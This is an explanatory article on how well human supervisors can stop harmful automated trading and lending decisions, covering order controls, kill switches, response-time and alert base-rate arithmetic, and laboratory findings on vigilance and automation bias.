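# Can human supervisors stop harmful automated trading and lending decisions in time?

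## What it means to intercept an automated trade or loan decision

Intercepting an automated trade or loan decision means stopping or changing it before it does harm, or before the harm becomes irreversible. Banks, brokers and lenders leave many everyday decisions to software. Trading programs determine when to send orders to an exchange, at what price and in what size, and lending programs score applications and approve or decline them. Firms often name a human supervisor to intercept these decisions. The supervisor's job differs a good deal between the two businesses because a trading error can do its damage in seconds, while a lending error usually harms one borrower at a time over months.

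The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, defines algorithmic trading broadly. Under its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), trading is algorithmic if a computer decides whether to start an order, sets its timing, price or quantity, or decides how to manage it afterwards. Software that only chooses where to send an order does not count. ESMA now considers professional trading without algorithms the exception. Some firms also use machine learning, including generative AI, to produce trading signals that more traditional software turns into orders, often without a person intervening.

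A person can supervise automated trading or lending software in two ways. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each automated action before it takes effect. For example, a trader reads the orders that a program proposes and clicks to release them. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can step in, as when a risk officer follows the firm's positions on a screen while the program trades. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are away from the desk, no orders go out under the first arrangement, but they keep going out under the second.

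Both arrangements rest on the hope that people will catch what software misses, especially in unusual cases. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) raise the objection that organisations often adopt these systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, then appoint human experts to catch the systems' mistakes. They describe the research on how well this works as mixed.

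### From the trader's screen to the exchange

A trader at a large bank often sends orders through several layers of the bank's own software before they reach an exchange. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Citigroup's London broker over a mistaken 2022 sale, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the firm's systems layer by layer.

An order starts at an entry screen, where the trader picks a share, or a basket of shares that trade together, and types in a size. On Citigroup's screen, traders could enter the size as an amount of money or a number of units, in separate fields. At this stage, only the trader can catch a mistake.

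The order management system, the software that holds and tracks the order, runs the first automatic checks. Some of these are soft blocks, which are warnings that the user can dismiss. Citigroup's system, for example, showed the trader a dismissible warning when the order for any single share in a basket passed $50 million. Others are hard blocks, which reject an order and which the individual trader cannot override. The same system cancelled any single share's order above $2 billion. ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can lift it, and it says traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting the rejected order into smaller pieces. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the warning harder to dismiss, for example by having the trader type the order's details again.

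The order next goes to an execution algorithm. Selling a very large order all at once would push the price down, so the algorithm splits it (the "parent") into many small "child" orders. A common method, volume-weighted average price (VWAP), spreads the child orders over the day roughly in proportion to the market's trading volume. Splitting helps a supervisor, because most of a mistaken order may still be unsold inside the firm hours after the trader submits it. But it also weakens any size limit that checks only child orders. If a trader means to sell 20,000 shares and types 20 million, the algorithm can create 40,000 child orders of 500 shares, all of which pass a limit of 5,000 shares per order. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the parent, to each child and to the running total of the children.

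While the algorithm runs, other automatic checks monitor the market's reaction. Citigroup had an internal circuit breaker that suspended further trading in a share once its price had moved 15 percent from its level when the order arrived. Exchanges have circuit breakers too, and one might pause trading in a share for a few minutes after its price drops by 10 percent. Staff on Citigroup's monitoring desk saw the suspensions as they happened and were authorized to release suspended orders back into the market, so a person at this stage can reverse an automatic stop as well as stop trading themselves.

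The router then picks a trading venue for each child order and sends it. Earlier checks do not help if the fault arises in the router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records that a firm lost over $460 million in 2012 after its router malfunctioned. A firm can place its last automatic internal check at the point where orders leave its systems. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covered ten trading firms, found that many ran their checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach of a limit could not leave the firm.

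The exchange also monitors orders when they reach it. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* requires trading venues to monitor members' orders individually and in aggregate, and to cap the rate at which orders arrive. Once a buyer takes a child order, the sale stands unless the exchange later annuls it.

A supervisor can stop a trading system with a kill switch, a control that cancels the system's open orders and prevents it from sending more. For example, a risk manager who notices a program quoting absurd prices for 300 stocks can withdraw all its orders with a single command. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows the control to be a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that one decision by the firm is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Completed trades stand, however, so the firm must hold the resulting positions or close them at whatever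 price the market then offers. Interception in trading therefore often only limits a loss that has already begun.

### From the loan application to the payout

A loan application passes through fewer machines than a trade, and the lender has more freedom over where to put people. HES FinTech's *What determines the process*, a page from a lending software manual, describes a system in which a lender can add or remove human review by changing a menu setting. One setting determines whether an employee must open and check the application before scoring; if it is set to "None", the application skips this check. Another determines whether an underwriter, the employee who judges credit risk, has a say in the final decision. A separate setting controls whether the system requests a file from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records.

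The first place to catch an error is the data check, if the lender has switched it on. Someone who compares the stated income with a payslip then can correct the figure before any later step uses it.

The software then scores the application. In Oracle's *Process Flow*, the manual for another such product, one score comes from the applicant's answers to a questionnaire and a second from figures such as salary, number of credit lines and the credit bureau's own score. The lender chooses the cut-offs. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's handbook for US bank examiners, *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), each bank decides where in the process to use scores and sets cut-offs to suit its appetite for risk. Lenders also apply policy rules, which are fixed conditions such as a minimum age or a ceiling on debt relative to income. A rule that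 declines everyone above the ceiling is roughly the lending equivalent of a hard block on orders.

Oracle's system can approve an application, decline it, or refer it to a person. Oracle's *Credit Card Application Assessment* explains that, for card applications, an employee who takes a referred case from the shared task list sees the system's recommendation along with the file. If the employee decides against that recommendation, the decision is an override.

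If underwriters see only the applications that the system refers to them, the score cut-offs determine which mistakes they can catch. Suppose a lender automatically approves scores of 700 or above, declines those below 600, and refers everything in between. An applicant who deserves a 720 has someone else's missed payments in her credit file. If the mix-up lowers her score to 670, an underwriter reviews her application and may spot the stray account. If it lowers her score to 570, the system declines her without human review, even though the error is larger.

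The last chance to stop an automatically approved loan is before the lender pays out the money. The lender decides how long that interval lasts, and it is short for lenders that advertise instant loans. After payout, the borrower owes a debt they may be unable to repay, and the remaining options are to repair the harm through a new payment plan, a write-off or compensation.

When a lender wrongly declines a loan, the harm starts with the refusal. The remaining remedy is an appeal, which the applicant usually has to request, and she may not know that the data were wrong. The lender also learns little from experience, because a declined applicant never builds up the repayment record that would reveal the mistake.

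### Stopping one decision and shutting down a system

A human safeguard can involve two tasks, which people tend to conflate. One is to stop a single bad decision, such as an order with three extra zeros or a loan to someone with a forged payslip. The other is to notice that the whole system has gone wrong and shut it down. ESMA's briefing separates the two for trading. Hard and soft blocks act on an individual order, while an alert from live monitoring can lead the firm to withdraw an algorithm from one market, switch it off altogether or use the kill switch.

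Detecting a forged payslip and detecting a system failure require different evidence. A careful reader can find the forged payslip in the applicant's file, but a system failure may leave nothing odd in any one file. Suppose a data feed starts to report existing debts as zero whenever the bureau's record is incomplete. Each affected applicant now looks like one of the many people without debts, so an underwriter has no reason to question any of them. The fault shows only in the totals, where an approval rate that had stayed near 60 percent all year reaches 68 percent by Thursday. Similarly, in trading, a child order for 500 shares looks the same whether it comes from a sensible parent order or from a program stuck in a loop.

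Lenders monitor overall results through regular reports on the scorecard, the formula behind the score. Siemens' *Credit Scoring Series Part Nine*, a software vendor's guide, describes reports that check whether new applicants still resemble those used to build the model and whether the score still ranks them the same way. Under the guide's thresholds, teams can ignore a small change, a moderate one may call for closer monitoring or recalibration, and a large one may call for rebuilding the model or switching to another. Rebuilding takes time, and the lender keeps using the old scorecard to decide cases meanwhile unless someone decides otherwise.

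Shutting down a system also has wider consequences than rejecting one order or one loan. A trading firm that switches off its program may be left with positions the program had not finished balancing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the technical rules for firms that trade by algorithm, requires that firms be able to shut a system down without causing disorderly trading. A lender that suspends automatic approval sends every application to a team of underwriters sized for the few that used to be referred to them. A supervisor who is unsure of a warning signal therefore has reasons to wait. The Commission's rules remove that initial decision in one case by requiring a trading system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Any delay by that employee loses the firm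 business instead of adding to the error.

A good record at one task is weak evidence about the other. An underwriter who overturns bad recommendations every week may never see the approval rate, and may lack the authority to suspend the scorecard even if she saw it.

### Five conditions for a meaningful interception

A supervisor can meaningfully intercept an automated trade or loan decision only if five conditions hold in that particular case. A supervisor's name on an organisation chart does not show that interception is possible. Later sections test the five conditions against experiments, field data and official reconstructions.

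1. The person receives the signal. The alert has to reach someone who is at the desk and paying attention. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention after many false or unimportant alerts, works against this: a clerk who has closed 200 harmless large-order alerts since breakfast gives the next one a glance. The FCA's 2025 review found some firms where a few employees handled a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, which is the sort of place to expect it, although the review did not measure attention.

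2. The person understands it. A single pop-up at Citigroup in 2022 held 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling; a message can be on the screen and tell the reader nothing. Automation bias belongs here too. It is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to miss a problem the system did not flag, without adequate checking: an underwriter sees "approve" at the top of the file and skims the bank statements.

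3. The person has the authority to act, and the means. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that disregards the supervisor's interventions by default.

4. The person acts in time. The measure is response time, which runs from the start of the harmful action to the moment the intervention takes effect. It includes noticing, working out the cause, getting permission and waiting for the cancellation to go through.

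5. The action reduces the harm. People also overrule systems that were right. An underwriter who rejects a sound approval on a hunch has intervened promptly and with full authority, and has left the applicant worse off.

Interception succeeds only if all five conditions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it had held, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). These figures are only an illustration, and the true ones will differ between a trading desk and a loan office.

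The list draws heavily on Sterz and colleagues, who say an effective supervisor needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds to the third condition, and knowledge to the first two. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, and they doubt that a normal person could do so while overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where almost nothing ever happens. They don't treat time as a separate requirement, although they include knowing when to act under knowledge. Trading needs a separate condition for time because a supervisor can have the power, knowledge and will to intervene and still act four minutes too late.

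Their fourth requirement, intention, has no counterpart among the five, but it still matters. A loan officer whose bonus depends on volume may see a doubtful approval, understand it, have the authority to stop it, and still let it proceed. On the list above, this would count as a failure to act in time, and the case record might look the same as if the officer had never noticed the problem.

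## What timing and alert arithmetic predict

Harm builds up while a human supervisor responds to an automated decision, so even the right response can come too late. Harmful decisions are also rare, so most of the alerts the supervisor reads will be about harmless ones.

### The response-time model

Response time has five parts. Detection lasts until the monitoring software registers something unusual, and noticing lasts until a person sees the alert. Diagnosis is the time that person needs to work out what has gone wrong, authorisation is the wait for permission to act, and execution runs from the decision until the last order is cancelled. If an alert appears five seconds after a fault starts but the supervisor is on the phone for the next two minutes, detection is quick but noticing is slow.

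If harm builds up at a constant rate *r* and the whole response takes time *T*, then

loss = *r* × *T*

A person can keep the loss under a ceiling *L* only if *T* is below *L*/*r*.

Suppose a faulty trading program loses $10 million a minute and the firm wants to lose no more than $5 million. All five parts of the response must finish within 30 seconds. Say the software takes 5 seconds to detect the fault, and the supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 3 minutes to find the cause, 2 minutes to get a manager's approval and 5 seconds to cancel the orders. The response takes 5 minutes 20 seconds, and the firm loses about $53 million.

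Better screens would help this firm very little, because halving the time for detection and noticing saves only 7.5 seconds, or $1.25 million. If the supervisor may stop the program first and investigate afterwards, the response time falls to 20 seconds and the loss to $3.3 million, which is under the ceiling. But a supervisor who stops programs before understanding them will also stop some that were working properly.

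With an automatic limit, the loss no longer depends on *T*. If software halts the program once its losses reach $5 million, the firm loses that amount plus whatever else the program loses before the halt takes effect. If the software checks every tenth of a second, the additional loss is about $17,000, whether or not a supervisor is present. The limit does not cover later price moves in the positions the firm still holds.

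### How fast people and markets are

In the simplest laboratory test of reaction speed, a person presses a button as soon as something appears on a screen. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues tested 1,469 adults this way and found an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. Choosing between two responses takes longer. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), the same team had 1,466 adults press one button for a blue P and another for letters of a different colour or shape. Participants took 550 milliseconds on average and pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. Averages in the other large studies the team lists range from 475 to 801 milliseconds.

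At $10 million a minute, the simple reaction costs about $38,000 and the choice reaction about $92,000. These are best cases because the volunteers had practised and knew that another stimulus would arrive within a couple of seconds. A supervisor may wait all day for one alert, on a screen full of other things. In the virtual-reality search tasks of *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, when the scene was moderately or highly complex, people already looking at the correct target took an average of 0.8 to 1.6 seconds to select it.

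Still, reaction speed is a small part of the problem. The oldest group in the choice test, aged 59 to 65, was 118 milliseconds slower than the youngest, aged 18 to 24. Replacing an older supervisor with a younger one would save the firm in the example about $20,000 out of $53 million.

Diagnosis matters far more than pressing the button, and button-pressing tests do not measure it. Nuclear power offers a rough comparison. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes simulator trials in which control-room crews faced faults hidden by misleading instruments. In one trial, a backup pump's gauge showed full flow while an open valve kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Crews had to recognise that the reading was false and start an emergency cooling procedure. They had 45 minutes to do so if they had shut the reactor down by hand, but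 only 13 if they had waited for the automatic shutdown, which came within about a minute of the main pumps failing. These are the times the test allowed, and crews may have needed more or less.

The trial also shows that crews could more than triple the time available for diagnosis by making a partial response in the first minute, before they understood the fault. A trading supervisor could gain time in a similar way by slowing a suspect program. If the supervisor cuts its order rate by 90% at the outset, and this also cuts the loss rate by 90%, the 30 seconds become five minutes.

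Response times also vary widely between people. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) reports that they differ by a factor of about ten between nuclear operating crews. An average response below *L*/*r* therefore does not ensure that every response is fast enough. If a trading desk responds in 15 seconds four times out of five and in 75 seconds the rest of the time, its average is 27 seconds, inside the 30-second window, but one incident in five still costs $12.5 million.

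Markets can move much faster than this. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied races in which several trading firms try to be first to act on the same out-of-date price. They used exchange messages that include failed attempts, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. For shares in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies, they found about one race per minute in each share, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The data are a decade old, covering nine weeks of trading on the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2016, according to the broker Lime's *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*

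A single race lasts microseconds, too short for any person to intervene, but it does little damage by itself, and the response-time model depends on how fast losses accumulate. Sudden price moves are closer to what a supervisor has to worry about. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson and colleagues examined very brief crashes and spikes. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr counted such events in more recent data. They looked for price moves of more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades and in less than 1.5 seconds. Among 100 heavily traded US stocks, they found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

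The increase is weaker evidence of a trend than it looks, because the two samples share only 81 stocks and a single day, 28 January 2021, accounts for 492 of the events. Of those, 444 were in American Airlines stock during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against a share rush to buy it back. The number of events also doesn't measure how many programs were faulty. Henrichs and colleagues attribute most of the events to moments when few orders were available to trade against, and note that human traders can trigger them too.

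Their data do show how little time a person may have. A firm holding $100 million of a stock that falls 0.8% within 1.5 seconds loses $800,000. In that time, someone already waiting at the stop button could press it but could not investigate anything. Most prices stayed at their new extreme at first, and it became clear within the next 50 to 100 trades whether they would recover almost fully or only partly. A supervisor who arrives after the move can still stop a program from trading at the distorted price.

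*Illusion of Control*, a paper on generative AI in finance, argues from human-factors research and past market failures that people are too slow to oversee high-frequency trading. It proposes automatic controls that pass only ambiguous cases to a person. The arithmetic supports this for errors that do their damage in seconds, but some trading errors are slower. If an algorithm spreads a mistaken sale evenly over the day and costs the firm $1 million an hour, the firm has five hours before it reaches the same $5 million ceiling, which is enough time for a phone call and a meeting.

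### The same model in lending

A reviewer can stop a single bad loan between the decision and the payout. If a lender approves a loan on Monday morning and pays it out on Wednesday morning, a reviewer who reaches the file on Tuesday can stop it. If the lender pays five minutes after the decision and a review takes four minutes, someone has to open the file within a minute of the decision.

The lender can avoid this rush by paying out most loans immediately and holding back only those that trigger an alert. If one application in 200 triggers an alert, that borrower waits a day or two, and the reviewer has time to read the file.

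When the whole system is faulty, harm accumulates loan by loan. If a broken income check approves ten unaffordable loans a day, and each eventually does $3,000 of harm, the total grows by $30,000 a day and reaches a ceiling of $300,000 in ten days. The outcome depends almost entirely on when someone notices the fault, because reaction speed is irrelevant on this scale. A weekly report on approval rates would leave at least three days to find the fault and fix it. With a monthly report, the harm could reach $900,000 before anyone looked. If the lender notices only when borrowers miss payments, say after 60 days, it will already have made loans that eventually do $1.8 million of harm.

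A wrongful decline involves no payout, so the lender can still reverse it weeks later, although the applicant may have taken a more expensive loan in the meantime. But someone first has to notice the mistake. Suppose a lender wrongly declines 1,000 people, 5% of them appeal, and staff correct 60% of the appealed decisions. Thirty people then get their loans. Handling appeals in one day instead of ten would not help the 950 who never appealed. If reviewers rechecked a random 2% of all declines, they would see about 20 of the 1,000 mistakes, even if no one appealed.

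### Why most alerts are false

An alert can save time by directing a person to a suspicious decision. How useful it is depends on the base rate, the share of decisions that are harmful. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

The detector raises 95 true alerts and about 5,000 false alarms, because it flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless decisions. Only 95 of the roughly 5,095 alerts, or 1.9%, concern a harmful decision. At 4 minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 340 hours, or three and a half hours per harmful decision flagged. Two or three full-time reviewers can keep up if the million decisions represent a month of lending, but the lender needs nearly 50 if they represent one day.

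In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful decisions that the detector flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A decision flagged by this detector is about 186 times as likely to be harmful as an average decision. But only one in 10,000 decisions is harmful, so only about 1.9% of flagged decisions are. People who overlook this base rate tend to read "catches 95%" as meaning that 95% of alerts are right, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

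Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago with intrusion detection software, which flags possible break-ins. Axelsson (1999) calculated that, on reasonable assumptions about how rare attacks are, a useful detector might need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000. His journal article *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* repeats the argument and concludes that false alarms limit such a system's effectiveness more than missed attacks do. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector in the example would raise about 10 false alarms alongside its 95 true alerts. The exact figure does not carry over to finance, because it depends on how common harmful decisions are.

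The effect can appear even when harmful decisions are not extremely rare. UT Austin's lecture notes *Intrusion Detection* give an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector classifies both attacks and normal traffic correctly 90% of the time. About 92% of its alarms are false.

### Thresholds and limited review time

Most detectors give each decision a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A firm that finds 5,000 alerts too many can raise the threshold, but it will then miss more harmful decisions. The table shows four settings for the same 1,000,000 decisions. The 95% row repeats the example above, and the rates in the other rows are invented to show a typical pattern.

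| Harmful decisions flagged | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful decisions missed | Share of alerts that are true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 19,998 | 1 | 0.5% | 1,340 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 5 | 1.9% | 340 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 7.4% | 72 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 33% | 10 |

Review time per harmful decision found rises as a firm tries to catch more of them. Moving from the 50% setting to the 80% setting finds 30 more, at about 2 hours of review each. The next 15 take about 18 hours each, and the last 4 take about 250 hours each. If an hour of review costs $50, finding each of those last four costs $12,500. That is worth spending to find a trading error that would lose $1 million, but not a loan that would do $2,000 of harm, so two firms with identical detectors can sensibly choose different thresholds.

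Now suppose the firm uses the 95% setting but has staff to review only half the alerts. If reviewers pick alerts at random, they will see about 47 or 48 of the 95 true ones, so they have a chance to stop fewer than half of the 100 harmful decisions. They may also misjudge some of those they see. If they recognise 80% of them, they stop 38.

Reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first should raise the number of harmful decisions staff see from 47 to 85, with the same detector and the same hours. The roughly 1,080 alerts that would pass the stricter 80% threshold contain 80 harmful decisions. Staff with time for half of all alerts can read all of these and about a third of the rest, which should yield another five. These figures treat every harmful decision as equally harmful. A firm whose losses come mostly from a few huge orders would do better to rank alerts by the money at stake as well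 as by score.

In trading, review time is also part of the response time. A program losing $10 million a minute loses $40 million during one four-minute review, and an alert with 30 others ahead of it in a single reviewer's queue waits two hours. A supervisor facing losses that fast can either stop the program on every alert before reviewing it or accept that the review will come too late.

At the 95% setting, about 98% of alerts are false, so stopping on every alert produces about 53 unjustified stops for each justified one. The policy pays only if a justified stop saves more than 53 times what an unjustified stop costs. If an interruption costs $100,000, the break-even point is $5.3 million, so the policy may pay for a program that could lose $50 million but not for one that could lose only $1 million. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in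 computer security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times as an alternative.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real harm rates change over time, so the total loss is the sum of the losses at each moment. A fault that starts at $1 million a minute and doubles every minute reaches the $5 million ceiling after about 2 minutes 10 seconds. A supervisor who assumed the starting rate would stay constant would expect to have five minutes. In a 1.5-second crash, the whole loss may come at the beginning. In that case, responding in 10 seconds instead of 10 minutes saves nothing unless the program is still trading.

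Harm can also look more sudden when it is measured less often. *Fact or friction* (2026) compares five-minute price data with records of every price change. In the five-minute data, the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, seems to contain several very large jumps. The finer data show a period of extreme volatility instead. A supervisor whose screen updates every five minutes could therefore see a single drop when a faster display would have shown a slide under way, with some time left to act.

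The alert calculation treats each alert as separate, but one fault can cause many. If a broken data feed produces 2,000 of the 5,000 false alarms, a reviewer who identifies the feed can dismiss them together and save about 133 hours. Related alerts also make a system-wide fault easier to find than a single bad decision. Suppose ten of the true alerts have the same cause. Staff who review a random half of all alerts will miss about five of the ten, but the chance that they see none is roughly one in 1,000. If someone recognises what the alerts have in common, staff could then trace the cause and fix the other cases too. But a detector that cannot pick up that cause will miss all ten cases.

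The calculation also leaves out alert fatigue. If reviewers pay less attention as false alarms rise, they can end up stopping fewer harmful decisions with a more sensitive detector. At the 99% setting, reviewers who recognise 70% of the harmful decisions they see would stop 69. At the 80% setting, with a twentieth of the false alarms, reviewers who recognise 90% would stop 72.

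## Laboratory experiments on monitoring, alarms and automation bias

The alert calculations assumed that a reviewer recognises a fixed share of the harmful decisions she sees, such as 80%. In laboratory experiments, people detect a smaller share when they watch a screen for a long time, when they are looking for something rare, and when software has already given them an answer. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1940s, mostly with clock hands, letters and simple forecasts, and rarely with much money at stake.

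### Long watches

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well British radar operators kept up their watch. After 30 minutes, the operators had lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also built a laboratory version of the job, in which volunteers typically spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small jumps, about one per second, and reported the occasional double jump.

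Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance as a monitoring task goes on, among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. People also differ widely in how well they monitor. *Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns* describes a modified clock test in which 44 volunteers caught 78% of the signals on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Only three made no mistakes.

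Long watches also slow people's responses. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement* and describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to targets over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. A trading supervisor near the end of a quiet hour may therefore miss more alerts and take longer to notice the rest.

Researchers usually analyse these misses with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for them. Sensitivity is the ability to tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. If *H* is the share of targets that a person reports, *F* is the share of non-targets that she wrongly reports, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

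sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of bad files and 16% of good ones. Her sensitivity is 2 and her criterion is 0. If she becomes more reluctant to flag files, and flags only 50% of bad ones and 2.3% of good ones, her criterion rises to 1. Her sensitivity is still 2, so she can tell the files apart as well as before, but she misses about three times as many bad ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the detection rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer has become more reluctant or less sensitive.

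Experimenters have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a watch. According to Klein and Feltmate, a later meta-analysis found that sensitivity fell in a wide variety of tasks, but Thomson and colleagues have since challenged this. They asked participants to watch for words naming four-legged animals, and mixed in words for other creatures that were easy to mistake for targets. They compared responses to the targets with responses to these lookalikes and found that the criterion had become stricter over time but sensitivity had not fallen.

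People may also stop paying attention for a while. They then miss real targets and raise no false alarms, which can look in the data like a stricter criterion for reporting a target. A rule that lets a supervisor stop a trading program on mere suspicion might help a supervisor who is reluctant to act, but it would not help one who has stopped paying attention.

### Rare targets

In the earlier alert example, one in 10,000 decisions was harmful, and people miss rare things more often even on a short task. Wolfe and colleagues started this line of research with an experiment that varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

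*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared displays in which targets appeared 1 to 30% of the time with displays in which they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter criterion for reporting one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The average shift in criterion is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results.

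A stricter criterion can be reasonable. Suppose the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 sees 1,000 files, of which 10 are bad. With the neutral criterion, she catches about eight bad files and wrongly flags 157 good ones. With the strict one, she catches five and wrongly flags 23. The neutral criterion therefore adds about 40 false flags for each extra bad file caught, so the strict one makes sense if a miss is less than 40 times as harmful as a false flag. The danger is that she uses the strict criterion for every kind of case, including an order that could lose the firm $50 million.

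Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They analysed data from 60 people, each of whom searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. But participants reported their own attention, and the experimenters did not control whose mind wandered, so this result is weaker evidence of a cause than the comparison between rare and common targets.

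### Following the machine's answer

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem the system did not flag, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that research has found both kinds of error in aviation and in monitoring tasks, with automated systems that did not use AI. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) and a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) are standard references. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites both for the finding that people prefer automated suggestions and disregard contradictory information from other sources, even when it is accurate.

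People make similar errors with suggestions that imitate the output of a language model. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten figures, which the instructions attributed to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes a language model had made on the same task. The researchers scored the workers' checks of the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

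Workers caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the accounting rules. One correct figure also required this knowledge, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly. A loan reviewer might similarly notice a mistyped salary but miss an income figure that counts a one-off bonus as regular pay.

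Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. If this holds for loan files, a lender cannot tell from the time spent on a file whether the reviewer has found its error. Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, so the requirement had little net effect on accuracy. Among workers who had answered an earlier survey, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors.

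Because every worker saw the AI's suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of these errors came from trusting the AI and how many from the difficulty of the task. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested the effect of the human check more directly in an experiment they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from other people. The experimenters chose nearly identical advice from the two sources and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

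When the students had to accept the advice without changing it, 66% chose the model over the human source. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

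That last result matters for interception because supervisors are most useful for catching the largest errors. But the students may have had no good way to recognise a large error from a short profile. A trader who knows that a client rarely orders more than 10,000 shares has a much better clue when the screen shows 10 million.

### Ignoring false alarms

People can also trust a system too little. Psychologists call alert fatigue caused by false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. False alarms often lead people to stop relying on an automated aid, according to the summary of human research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use security software.

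Klein and Feltmate describe a habit that could produce this effect. In watch-keeping tasks, people start out expecting more targets than there are, then gradually respond less often until their response rate roughly matches the true rate of targets. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this account. Those studies concerned detecting targets rather than answering alarms. If the same habit applied to the earlier example, where only 1.9% of 5,095 alerts were true, a reviewer would act on about 95 alerts. If she could not tell true alerts from false ones, she would act on only about two of the 95 true ones.

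It probably takes more than a few errors to produce this much distrust. Beck and colleagues showed some workers three wrong suggestions first and others three right ones, which made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. Three errors is a mild test compared with the 200 harmless alerts a clerk might see in a morning, and the study used wrong suggestions rather than false alarms. The workers may also have judged each figure on its merits, in which case the early errors would not have affected how they judged later suggestions.

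### Taking back control

A supervisor who has only been watching a system has to work out what it is doing before she can correct it. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Passive monitoring can weaken her awareness of the situation and, over time, can erode the skills she needs to do the job by hand.

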